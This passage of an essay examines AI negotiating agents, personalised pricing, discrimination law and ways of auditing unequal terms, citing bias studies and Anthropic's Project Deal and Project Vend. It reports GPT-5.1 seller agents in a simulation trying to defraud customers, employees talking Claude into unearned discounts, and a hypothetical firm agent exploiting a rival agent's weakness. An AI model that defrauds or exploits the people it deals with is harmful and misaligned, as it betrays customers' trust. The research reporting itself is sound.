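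These are simple comparisons of averages, and the years before the rule included the Covid lockdowns, which cut claims. To estimate the rule's own effect on prices, Chan and colleagues compared policies that had involved a lot of price walking with policies that had involved little, before and after the change. In motor insurance, the rule lowered the average price by £6.63 per policy (plausible range £0.68 to £12.59). They found no significant effect in home insurance. They couldn't tell from their data whether the people who gained were vulnerable people who had struggled to shop around or rich people who hadn't bothered.

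After 2022, insurers still earned somewhat higher margins on customers who had been with them longer. FCA supervisors looked into individual firms and mostly accepted their explanations, such as an uneven mix of customer groups, or found technical errors. Chan and colleagues also describe two ways in which firms might avoid the rule. A firm can run several brands, attract newcomers to one with low prices, raise that brand's prices for everyone once it has enough customers, and then repeat the process with another brand. Or it can launch a cheap "bronze" policy for newcomers and rename the existing policy "silver". In both cases, new and old customers pay the same price for the same product, but the firm has arranged for them to buy different products. The number of basic car policies listed by the comparison site Go.Compare almost tripled after the rule began, although rising living costs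 may also explain the increase.

### Urban and rural customers

Comparing averages without adjusting for risk hid the overcharging of loyal motorists, and adjusting for the wrong factor can hide just as much. Suppose an agent sells the repair contract to eight people. Group A has three urban customers and one rural, and group B has one urban and three rural. The agent charges urban customers $90 and rural customers $110.

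| | Urban customers at $90 | Rural customers at $110 | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | 1 | $95 |
| Group B | 1 | 3 | $105 |

Group B pays $10 more on average, but within each region both groups pay the same price, $90 for urban customers and $110 for rural ones. The firm will want to compare people within regions, while group B will want to compare all customers together.

We can settle who is right from the cost of service, but not from the arithmetic. If a rural contract costs the firm $20 more to honour, the $20 rural surcharge only passes on that cost, which explains the difference between the groups. If rural and urban service cost the same, region is only a proxy for group membership, and the $10 gap remains unexplained. If rural service costs $8 more, the surcharge is $12 too high. Because the share of rural customers is 50 percentage points higher in group B than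 in group A, the extra cost then explains $4 of the average gap and leaves $6 unexplained.

Region can be a proxy for group B even if the firm didn't choose it to harm that group. The firm may have noticed that rural customers have fewer repair shops to choose from and will therefore pay more. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule. Maryland's new law on personal grocery prices exempts price differences based on costs or on "differences in supply or demand" between locations, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). If the firm sold groceries instead of repair contracts, it could try to defend the $20 surcharge under that law by pointing to weaker rural competition, even if delivery cost nothing extra. A rule that allows only cost-based differences would exclude that defense.

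A real cost difference may not settle the question either. Rural visits might cost $20 more because the firm closed its country depot and keeps all its technicians in the city, near group A. The firm would then be partly responsible for the difference, and it would be worth asking why the depot closed. If the depot was losing money, it would be harsh to call that discrimination.

### Controls that hide discrimination

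To "control for" a fact means to compare only people who share it. This comparison misleads when the fact itself results from unfair treatment. If a lender was slow to offer women a payment holiday, more women will have missed payments. An agent that charges everyone with a missed payment the same higher rate treats men and women with identical records alike, but it carries the earlier unfairness into its prices.

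Equal pay law has a safeguard against this. The National Archives' *V Barnard v Hampshire and Isle of Wight Fire and Rescue Authority* (2024) sets out the relevant parts of the Equality Act. If a woman and a man do equal work and a term in her contract is less favourable than the corresponding term in his, the law improves hers to match. The employer can defend the difference by showing that it is due to a "material factor", but relying on that factor must not itself treat her less favourably because of her sex. If the factor puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must also show that using it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

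Barnard did administrative work for a fire service under one national set of terms, known as the Green Book. She compared herself with firefighters on the Grey Book, which was more demanding in some ways but more generous in pay, hours and holidays. If she could have compared herself only with others on the Green Book, she would have had no case, because her complaint was about the difference between the books. A firm's AI agent creates the same problem when it sorts customers into "standard" and "priority" tiers and then treats everyone in each tier alike. An auditor who compares customers only within tiers will find nothing wrong, even if the sorting was biased.

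Legitimate costs can also fall more heavily on one group. Chan and colleagues note that customers who use the telephone cost insurers more to serve than those who use a website, and are more often elderly. An insurer that wants the same margin from everyone will charge telephone users slightly more. Elderly customers will then pay more on average, even if a comparison that controls for the cost of service shows no difference.

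No statistical procedure can identify the tainted controls, because that requires knowing how each fact came about. A reasonable practice is to have the firm report the gap with and without controls and justify each control that shrinks it. In the region example, the firm would report a $10 gap without controls and no gap with them, and would then have to produce its rural service costs.

### Classes of one

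A firm that dislikes the gap it first measures can keep adding facts about its customers until no gap remains. Suppose it describes customers by ten facts, each with five possible values. That makes 9,765,625 kinds of customer. A firm with 200,000 customers would have about one for every 49 kinds, so most would be the only customer of their kind and have no one to compare themselves with. The firm could then truthfully claim that it treats all customers of the same kind alike.

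Marketing already comes fairly close to this. Spivack gives the example of a market segment of new parents who earn over $80,000 a year and buy groceries online at least once a month. The Maryland law leaves room for such segments. Ro (2026) points out in *Maryland enacts a first-of-its-kind surveillance pricing law, but there are loopholes* that the law's bans on higher personal prices cover prices set for "a specific consumer" or "a single consumer", and that legislators removed "or a group of consumers" before passing it. A grocer might therefore argue that it set its price for the new parents as a group, even in a town where only one family fitted the description.

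Conversations make the problem worse because no two are the same, so if the transcript defines the comparison class, every customer is in a class of one. Buyers' agents that conceal who they act for make comparison harder still, since the firm may not know whether two buyers have the same appliance or even whether they are two people.

One remedy is to let a fact divide a class only if it changes the expected cost of the deal or is another permitted ground, and if the firm named it before setting the price. The drawback is that some useful distinctions only become apparent with experience, so a firm would misprice some contracts while it waited for its next list of grounds. But if the firm could rule out a customer's comparators each time it thought of a new difference, the customer could never win a complaint about unequal treatment. The condition that limits price gaps in proportion to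 how different people are also helps, because it allows Ben to be compared with someone who is merely similar.

A hypothetical comparator also avoids the shortage, as in the insurance rule, which needs no second customer. This approach suits an AI agent better than a human salesperson, because a firm can run its agent on a copy of Ben's case but can't ask a salesperson to forget Ben and serve him again as a stranger. The firm still has to decide what to change in the copy, so the comparison class can again be too narrow. If the copy keeps every word Ben typed, including his mention of the insulin in his fridge, the agent will treat the copy as badly as it treated him.

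### May the conversation define a class?

There is a fairly good case for letting an agent consider a rival's quote when it sets a customer's price. The quote is a fact about the market, any customer can get one, and the firm may lose the sale by ignoring it. The agent can also ask every customer whether they have one. But the quote has to be real, or the firm is rewarding customers who lie. Matching quotes can also reproduce other firms' discrimination. If rivals quote men $85 and women $95, an agent that matches every quote will charge women $10 more, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

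There is little reason to group customers by tone. A curt customer costs no more to insure or do repairs for than a friendly one, and tone varies with age, culture, disability and fluency in the language. If a customer threatens staff, the agent should end the conversation rather than raise the price. If the agent's prices vary with politeness, the firm should correct that fault rather than put polite people in a separate class.

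Persistence is harder to judge, because haggling is supposed to reward people who ask. The FCA's rule is a compromise. When an insurer calculates what a new customer would pay, it must take account of the discounts it negotiates with individual newcomers. If 40% of newcomers negotiate £40 off, the average discount is £16, and the insurer could comply by taking £16 off every renewal price. After sending a compliant renewal notice, the insurer may agree a further discount with anyone who haggles, but it may not communicate with long-standing customers in a way that makes them less likely than others to negotiate. The FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance* still tells customers that they can benefit from bargaining with their insurer.

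That last restriction matters even more for an agent that talks, because its replies influence who persists. Suppose everyone who asks twice gets $10 off. When a man first asks for a discount, the agent tends to say it will see what it can do, and 60% of men ask again. When a woman asks, it tends to say that the price is already very competitive, and 30% of women ask again. On average, the men get $6 off and the women get $3, but comparing people who asked the same number of times shows no gap. Persistence depends on how the agent answered the first request, so controlling for it hides the discrimination. An auditor should compare customers as they were before the agent said anything.

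A firm may therefore reward persistence only if its agent encourages everyone equally to persist, starting by telling them that the price is negotiable.

### When to compare, and with what price

Whether two customers are comparable may change over time. According to vLex's summary of her case, Barnard compared herself with the two firefighters only for the period when they were seconded to non-operational roles, during which, she said, their work was like hers.

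Customers seem to expect a shop to charge everyone the same price only over a very short period. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC proposes policy statement on personalized pricing* quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's view that shoppers expect the shelf price to be what anyone else would pay "at the same store at the same time". Greenberg Traurig's *FTC seeks public comment on proposed policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, made a similar claim about listed prices in general. On this view, the comparator is the next person in the shop, whatever that person earns or has bought before. Such expectations are a sensible starting point because a customer who relies on them won't think to check, but few people have settled expectations about negotiating with a machine.

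An earlier wording of the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* referred to prices that varied "within the same business day". That would have covered a bakery that marks down its bread at five o'clock. The final definition depends on personal data instead. The insurance rule compares prices at the moment when the firm prepares the renewal notice. If the customer then changes the level of cover, the firm can price the change as of the day it prepared the notice or the day of the change. A precise moment is easy to check, but firms can easily exploit it. An insurer could raise its prices for newcomers on the days when it prepares renewals, though the FCA's general ban on systematically disadvantaging long-standing customers would probably prohibit doing this regularly.

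A workable window for comparing customers would last as long as the firm's costs and its instructions to the agent stay the same, and would restart when either changes. If the agent sells only a few contracts an hour, limiting the comparison to "the same time" would leave almost no customers to compare. A whole year would include plenty, but wages and the price of parts change over a year. The firm would have to log changes to its costs and instructions, or it could explain away any gap between customers by saying that its policy had changed.

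Maryland's ban covers only the use of personal data to set a *higher* price, and Ro notes that the law doesn't define the baseline price. Consumer Reports, which campaigned on the law, objects that this lets a shop market everything as a discount. The repair contract has a list price of $100, so Ana's $85 and Ben's $98 both count as discounts. But if nine customers in ten pay $85, Ben's $2 discount is better described as a $13 surcharge.

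Under Spivack's standard, a real baseline is a price that the firm has recently offered to the public in good faith, in the normal course of business and for a reasonable time. Where prices change constantly, the baseline is the price that general market factors, such as supply, demand and cost, would have produced for that customer. The $100 list price may meet this standard if anyone could have bought at that price, even if most people bargained. A firm whose agent haggles should therefore also compare each price with what customers in the same class typically paid. Ben would then learn that he paid $2 less than the list price but $13 more than almost everyone else.

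## Where language-model negotiators produce unequal terms

If nine customers in ten pay $85 and Ben pays $98, the firm may have had no reason for the difference, because a language model can produce such a gap without being told to. In experiments, the terms have depended on hints about who the other person was, on which model acted for that person, on how they argued, and on chance.

### Names and other hints of identity

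The best-known test of names is old for this field. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 what opening offer a buyer should make to a private seller. They used 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women, and asked each question 100 times per name. They also varied how much information about the item they gave GPT-4.

| What GPT-4 knew | Average offer, Black-associated names | Average offer, white-associated names | Gap |
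|---|---|---|---|
| A car, no details | $16,410 | $18,718 | $2,308 |
| Its make, model and year | $8,175 | $8,199 | $24 |
| The same, plus a book value of $15,000 | $12,315 | $12,461 | $146 |
| A house, no details | $351,640 | $348,488 | −$3,152 |
| Its description, size and location | $275,710 | $302,528 | $26,818 |
| The same, plus an estimated value of $500,000 | $449,412 | $449,675 | $263 |

When GPT-4 had no details about the car, its offer varied by about 12% with the seller's name. Adding the make, model and year removed nearly all of that gap, but adding details about the house created a large one. Some answers about the house included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. Only providing an estimate of the item's value kept the gap small for both the car and the house.

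That is fairly good news for firms, whose agents normally have a list price to work from. But an agent can only learn from a list price what the repair contract is worth, not how much of a discount Ben should get. Salinas and colleagues also asked the models for a single number rather than having them negotiate.

In *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games*, Khaki and Choi had GPT-4 Turbo bargain as buyers and sellers of both sexes and four racial groups. A player that knew the other's sex and race made more profit than it did when neither side knew. In *Kiss up, Kick down*, a 2024 experiment with pictures, GPT-4o offered an average of $57.11 to a counterpart who looked mild and $51.77 to one who looked very aggressive. Claude 3 Haiku's offers didn't vary with the counterpart's picture.

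Newer models do better, at least in one-off decisions. In *Beyond the Binary*, from July 2026, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six models 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, each with a photograph of the damage. They varied the claimant's recorded gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified) and whether the model also saw a name, a written account of the accident, both or neither. That made 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations. When the models saw both the name and the account, none of them treated men and women significantly differently. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no significant gender gap in any version.

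GPT-4o did much worse, with seven significant gaps in the payout. Given a name but no account, it awarded women on average $128 less than men and $288 less than claimants of unspecified gender. Given an account but no name, it awarded non-binary claimants $236 more than men. GPT-5, its successor, had only one significant gap, of $136.

The study used only one name for each gender (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor), so the advantage for claimants of unspecified gender may be partly due to the name Taylor. That would fit the fact that the advantage was no longer significant once the researchers removed the names. The study also had no correct payout to compare with, so the gaps don't show whether GPT-4o paid women too little or other people too much.

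Other recent tests find little effect from names. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a preregistered test in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for a mortgage, a promotion or some other benefit, then swapped the sexes and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, but differences by ethnicity were very small.

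There is also some evidence of unequal interest rates. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked models to recommend mortgage rates for simulated applicants, changing only the stated race. The gaps between races were generally smaller when the models had more financial information, much as GPT-4's car offers converged when it had more information about the car.

Changing only customers' names may be the wrong way to test a negotiating agent for bias, because customers also reveal their background by how they write. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling race across three tasks and three models. Names and past dialogue produced little average difference between Black and white users, but dialect and explicit labels often did. An audit that used one kind of cue would have disagreed with the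 majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. So a firm that swaps names and finds no gap still doesn't know how its agent treats customers who write in dialect.

Few studies directly test price concessions. Most of this research measures a decision or a single figure, and even *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models acting as agents, covers decisions such as hiring and lending. No published experiment seems to compare the discounts a current model gives to customers of different races or sexes when it sells to them over several turns. The clean results on insurance claims may or may not carry over to haggling.

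### When one customer has a weaker agent

The evidence is better on what happens when people's agents run on different models. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long marketplace in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system, and nobody could intervene once trading began. People then handed over the actual goods.

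Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew which model they had. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Agents made 782 deals across all four markets.

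In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

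The participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the outcomes of all four markets, 17 of them preferred Opus's results, but 11 still preferred Haiku's.

The average fairness rating can hide large differences, because a 1 and a 7 average to 4. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, which probably made the market less adversarial than most. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so Opus's advantage may come partly from finding better trading partners, as Anthropic acknowledges.

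*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier simulation, in which nine models haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest, played both sides, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price on average. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%. Across three weak models, buyers paid up to about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and sellers earned about 9.5% less. Property must dominate those last two figures, since the average payment was over $1.4 million.

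The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a GPT-3.5 buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points against a GPT-3.5 seller. If this holds in real shops, a firm that upgrades its agent could gain more from customers than they could win back by upgrading their own agents.

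A generous budget also made buyers' agents bargain less hard, although Zhu and colleagues had told them to get the lowest possible price. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Two people with the same agent could therefore pay different prices for the same car because one had authorised it to spend more. Some agents with large budgets paid more than the list price after telling the seller how much they could spend.

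The models in that simulation are now outdated, but better models don't seem to close the gap. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a study of more than 5,000 games between over 30 models, found that more capable models produced larger combined gains, but stronger agents also took more from weaker ones. Models of similar strength can also get different results. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, swapping which company's model sold and which bought shifted the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points.

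Giving everyone the same model wouldn't make the results equal. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no access to those facts. The differences came from how people instructed their agents. A model may also suggest too low an opening figure to some people. ZME Science reports that Sorokovikova and colleagues found more worrying signs of bias when they asked five models for salary advice than when they had the models take tests or grade answers.

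### Profiting from a weak agent

Suppose Ana's agent gets a repair contract for $85 and Ben's weaker agent agrees to $98 for the same one. The firm has a decent defence, because it didn't choose Ben's agent, may not know which model he uses, and applied the same rule to both customers. Few people would expect a landlord to lower the rent because the tenant's lawyer was inexperienced. If firms had to make up for every customer's bad bargaining, Ana would gain nothing by having a good agent.

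But a tenant can at least ask about a lawyer's record, while the people with Haiku thought their deals were as fair as everyone else's. Someone who doesn't know he is losing money has no reason to switch models. Better models also tend to cost more. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers with small models on their own devices facing merchants with large ones in the cloud. If poorer customers have weaker agents, a firm will charge them more without asking about their income.

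Whether a higher price wrongs Ben depends largely on whether the firm's agent responds to his offer or to his agent's weakness. Suppose the firm accepts any offer of $85 or more. Ana's agent opens at $85 and Ben's at $98, and the firm accepts both. Ben has paid too much, but the firm did nothing to cause that. Suppose instead that the firm's agent recognises from a few phrases that Ben's agent runs on a model that usually gives in after two refusals, and therefore refuses twice. Ben's price then depends on a weakness that he probably doesn't know about and that has nothing to do with the cost of serving him. That wrongs him in much the same way as charging a customer more for sounding naive.

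The firm also shouldn't accept $120 from Ben's agent for a contract listed at $100, just as a shop assistant handed $120 for a $100 item would give change.

This kind of exploitation can happen without anyone at the firm deciding on it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market much like a repair business, with GPT-5.1 as both sellers and customers. Each customer has a small problem or a big one, and only the seller knows which. The small treatment costs the seller 2 and the big one 6. When sellers must charge the listed price of the treatment they provide, a seller who lists the two at 3 and 7 earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. If it lists them at 3 and 8, it earns 2 on the big treatment and does best by selling it to everyone.

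The customers' agents largely ignored such incentives and focused on low prices. The sellers' agents tried to defraud customers when they could, unless Erlei and Meub had given those agents a goal that included other people's welfare. Both sides used the same model, so Ben can't count on a stronger agent to protect him. The case for restraint is strongest here, because the firm would be exploiting something it knows about Ben's fridge that his agent doesn't.

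### Talking an agent into a discount

Customers can exploit the firm's agent too. In Project Vend, an experiment that preceded Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude run a small business from its office. The company's 2025 report describes how employees talked Claude into giving them discount codes and even free goods. Colleagues who paid the marked price subsidised these concessions.

In Project Deal, by contrast, telling agents to negotiate aggressively did not seem to affect prices significantly. Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from sellers who asked for aggression sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic adjusted for that. Buyers who asked for aggression paid an estimated $0.56 more than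 other buyers, which wasn't significant either.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The statistics for aggressive buyers imply a margin of error of about $4 either way, so aggression could have saved them as much as having Opus did, and the experiment might not have detected it. The two projects also tested different things, since people at the office shop made their own arguments and could try another when one failed, while people in the marketplace gave Claude instructions in advance and it did all the negotiating. A model told to be tough may still bargain much as it usually does.

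Larger studies suggest that manner and instructions do matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents reached more deals and did better overall. Walsh, writing about the competition for MIT Sloan, notes that aggressive agents sometimes secured strong terms but were more likely to end up with no deal. Patience may matter most. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the level of patience in an agent's instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. "Be patient" may be easier to follow than "be tough" because it means turning down early offers.

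A negotiator can also get better terms by lying. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found that a model won substantially more often against another model when it pretended to be desperate. An agent that concedes more to people who seem desperate therefore rewards customers who invent a crisis.

A charming seller can also win over a buyer's agent. In a transcript from *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), GPT-4o, as the buyer's agent, tries to rent an apartment listed at $2,750. It opens at $1,530 and moves up to $1,900. When the seller then asks for $2,450, GPT-4o agrees at once and thanks the seller for being so flexible.

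### Asking twice

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to an identical prompt. This is why Salinas and colleagues asked each question 100 times. Their published confidence intervals imply that, when the prompt gave no details about the car, GPT-4's offers for Black-associated names had a standard deviation of roughly $5,300. Two offers for the same seller could therefore easily differ by more than the average racial gap, which was $2,308. When GPT-4 was given the car's book value, the standard deviation fell to about $500.

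Random variation can differ between groups. With no details, the standard deviation was only about $3,400 for white-associated names, smaller than for Black-associated names. In GPT-4o, it was larger for white-associated names, at about $5,300 compared with $4,200 for Black-associated names. If a firm's agent varied its quotes like this, two groups could pay the same on average even though one group's quotes varied much more.

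It is harder to tell how much of the variation in the insurance study was chance. The figures for GPT-4o's $128 gap between men and women imply that the difference between its two payouts on the same claim had a standard deviation of about $1,800. Some of that is surely random, but Huang and colleagues ran each version of a claim only once per model, so they couldn't measure the noise floor (the variation in an agent's answers when nothing about the case has changed).

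In a single claim, that much variation could easily hide a $128 bias. Over many claims, though, the random variation averages out and the bias remains. Huang and colleagues note that a mid-sized American car insurer typically handles more than 165,000 claims a year. If half of those came from women, underpaying each claim by $128 would cost the women more than $10 million in total.

Software details unrelated to the customer can have a similar effect. In Rozado's tests, the models chose the person listed first in the prompt 57.2% of the time, a slightly stronger tendency than their preference for women. If an agent has one discount left and must choose between Ana and Ben, the result may depend on whose file the software loads first.

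## Auditing from outside with testers, shoppers and data requests

Ben can see his own $98 quote but not Ana's $85. As the retail analyst Neil Saunders points out in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), online shoppers see only the prices in their own browser. An outsider who suspects unequal treatment therefore has to gather quotes to compare. The best model for testing a haggling agent is a 1995 study of car dealers.

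### Haggling for cars in Chicago

Ayres and Siegelman's *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995) reports a paired test, in which two testers alike in all but one respect seek the same deal. The study used 38 testers at 153 randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago. Two visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained for the same model of car. One was always a white man, and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man.

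All the testers were between 28 and 32 and had three or four years of education after high school, and the researchers judged them to be of average attractiveness. They wore similar sportswear, arrived in similar rented cars and said they could arrange their own finance. They trained for two days. Nobody told them that a second tester would visit or that the study was about discrimination, so they had no reason to act in ways that would produce the expected result.

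Each tester picked a car and waited for an offer, asking for one after five minutes if none came. Five minutes later, the tester offered what the researchers estimated the car had cost the dealer. From then on, the tester followed one of two rules. Under "split the difference", each new offer was halfway between the dealer's last offer and the tester's own. Under "fixed concession", the tester raised the offer by 20% of the gap between it and the sticker price, whatever the dealer did. The test ended when the dealer accepted an offer or refused to continue, and no tester bought a car.

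The table gives the dealers' average offers as amounts above the estimated cost of the car.

| Tester | Tests | First offer | Final offer | Final gap with white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | |
| White women | 53 | $1,127 | $656 | $92 |
| Black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | $411 |
| Black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 |

In 43.5% of the pairs, the first offer the white man received, before any haggling, was lower than the final offer the other tester received. The gaps for Black testers were far too large to be due to chance. When Ayres and Siegelman compared testers only within pairs, the gap for white women was $129 and not statistically significant.

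That last result is weak evidence of equal treatment. The published figures imply that the difference between the two final offers in a pair had a standard deviation of about $900. With 53 pairs, the true gap had to be about $350 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a $129 gap as reliably would have taken around 380 pairs.

Live testers may differ in ways that nobody scripted. *Race effects on eBay* (2015) points out that differences in behaviour or demeanour that go along with race are hard to rule out. Ayres and Siegelman's best answer to this objection is the dealers' first offer, which came before the testers had said much and was already $935 higher for Black men than for white men.

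Ayres and Siegelman couldn't establish why the dealers did this. Black testers got no better terms from Black salesmen or at minority-owned dealerships, though the sample included few such dealerships. They thought dealers might be guessing how much each customer would pay, but the data didn't strongly support any single explanation.

A year later, *Dealer Price Discrimination in New Car Purchases* (Goldberg, 1996) looked at what real buyers in a national survey had paid and found that their personal characteristics didn't explain the discounts they got. Both results can be right, because the testers went to random dealerships and all bargained the same way, while real buyers choose where to shop and how hard to push. A paired test measures how a seller treats comparable people, which may differ from what each group ends up paying.

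Goldberg reconciled the two findings by examining how discounts were distributed as well as their average. Ayres and Siegelman had similarly argued that a dealer could profit from opening high with every member of a group if enough of them would pay a large markup, even if the group would pay little on average. An auditor who reports only average prices could miss this.

### Returning a hat without a receipt

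A shop can also treat customers unequally after the sale, by enforcing its rules more strictly against some of them. Furth-Matzkin (2022), in *Discriminatory Enforcement of Consumer Contracts*, tested this at 59 shops in downtown Chicago, all of which required a receipt for a refund. The research team bought hats, gloves and similar items for $20 to $30 each, paying cash so the shops wouldn't have the buyers' details. Then 19 students, some Black and some white, took the unworn items back without receipts. They followed the same script and asked for a manager if the clerk offered anything less than a refund.

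Over 203 visits, clerks immediately offered refunds to 9% of white testers and 2% of Black testers. In all, 74% of white testers and 59% of Black testers got a refund, an exchange or store credit. The gap widened when testers asked for a manager. Furth-Matzkin adds in the published version, *Racial Discrimination in Retailers' Willingness to Accept Returns* (2025), that white women were treated most favourably.

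The standard error implies that the true difference in getting any concession could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 percentage points, and there were too few visits to show whether the clerk's own race mattered. But an audit of prices in these shops would probably have found no gap, because everyone pays what is on the tag.

Leniency can be worth a lot to customers. Furth-Matzkin cites research by Manisha Padi on American mortgages between 2000 and 2008, which found that 40% of borrowers who fell behind avoided foreclosure because the companies servicing their loans used their discretion. Borrowers in richer neighbourhoods were more likely to benefit. To test whether a firm's agent is equally lenient with comparable customers, auditors would have to buy repair contracts, pay late and ask the agent to waive the fee. This is slow and costs money, but a test that only compares quotes can't detect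 unequal leniency.

### Invented customers

Online, an auditor can use fake accounts to test how a site treats different customers. In 2014, Aniko Hannak and colleagues compared what 16 shopping and travel sites showed to more than 300 real users, then used fake accounts to test possible causes of the differences, such as the visitor's browser or earlier purchases. They found some form of personalisation on nine of the sites, in prices or in the order of products. They also ran identical control accounts. Two identical visitors can see different prices because stock has changed or the site is running a random test, so a difference between a test account and a control is weak evidence of personalisation unless it exceeds the usual difference between two controls.

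A simpler test changes only where the visitor seems to be. *Your Data, Their Profit* (Owens, 2026), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, cites a 2025 news report that a New York hotel room cost more than $800 a night for someone browsing from San Francisco and $318 for someone in Kansas City. (Owens runs Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank that campaigns against personalised pricing.) A tester needs several visitors from each city to attribute a gap like that to location, since two people in San Francisco might also see different prices.

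In *Price and Prejudice*, a preliminary draft, Asad, Ahmad and Majid (2024) came closer to what an auditor of a haggling agent would have to do. They bargained by chat with sellers on Facebook Marketplace in Pakistan, using invented profiles with male and female names. They took common names from a public tax directory and dropped any that indicated caste or ethnicity. One profile asked for the price, requested a discount without naming a figure and kept nudging until the seller agreed or refused. At least 24 hours later, a profile of the other sex did the same with that seller. They randomised which sex went first and never used the same first or last name twice with one seller.

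Prices did not differ significantly, but sellers sent women more unsolicited messages and friend requests after the sale. Auditors who recorded only prices would have missed this unequal treatment.

Both profiles contacted 532 sellers, but the price result covers only the 42% who agreed a final price with both. Many others stopped replying or had run out of stock. If a seller quotes a price to a man and ignores a woman, comparing only completed pairs leaves out the worst treatment, so auditors should count failed conversations as results too.

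### Everyone looks at once

Invented customers have no history with a firm, so they can't show how it treats people it knows. Auditors can recruit real customers instead. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests of the American grocery service Instacart that the think tank ran with Consumer Reports and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part, most of them by video call. In each test, participants chose the same shop, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. Because they all did this at once, ordinary price changes over the day couldn't explain differences between their prices.

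Only 193 of the submissions were usable, as many volunteers had missed an item or chosen the wrong size or shop. About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13%, and at most 23%, above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7%.

The screenshots also showed that shoppers offered the same price were sometimes shown different discounts. At one Safeway, everyone saw a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others.

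Groundwork Collaborative found no meaningful link between prices and the shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. Location doesn't seem to explain the gaps either, because volunteers who shopped from one conference room got similar results. Most shoppers fell into a few groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. These findings fit Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal data.

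It doesn't prove the statement. With 193 people spread across five tests, a small effect of income or race could easily go unnoticed, and the researchers didn't collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests. Instacart also said that brands advertising on its platform might use data about shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts.

The report's most striking figure, a cost of about $1,200 a year for a family of four, is less reliable than the price gaps it found. The figure is roughly 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket. If Instacart assigned prices at random for each test, most families would sometimes have got lower prices.

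The test still had quick results. Groundwork Collaborative and its partners published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests, so that two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices. But it told Consumer Reports that shops and brands could still test different promotions and discounts on its customers (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). Auditors who repeated the test would need to compare coupons as well as prices.

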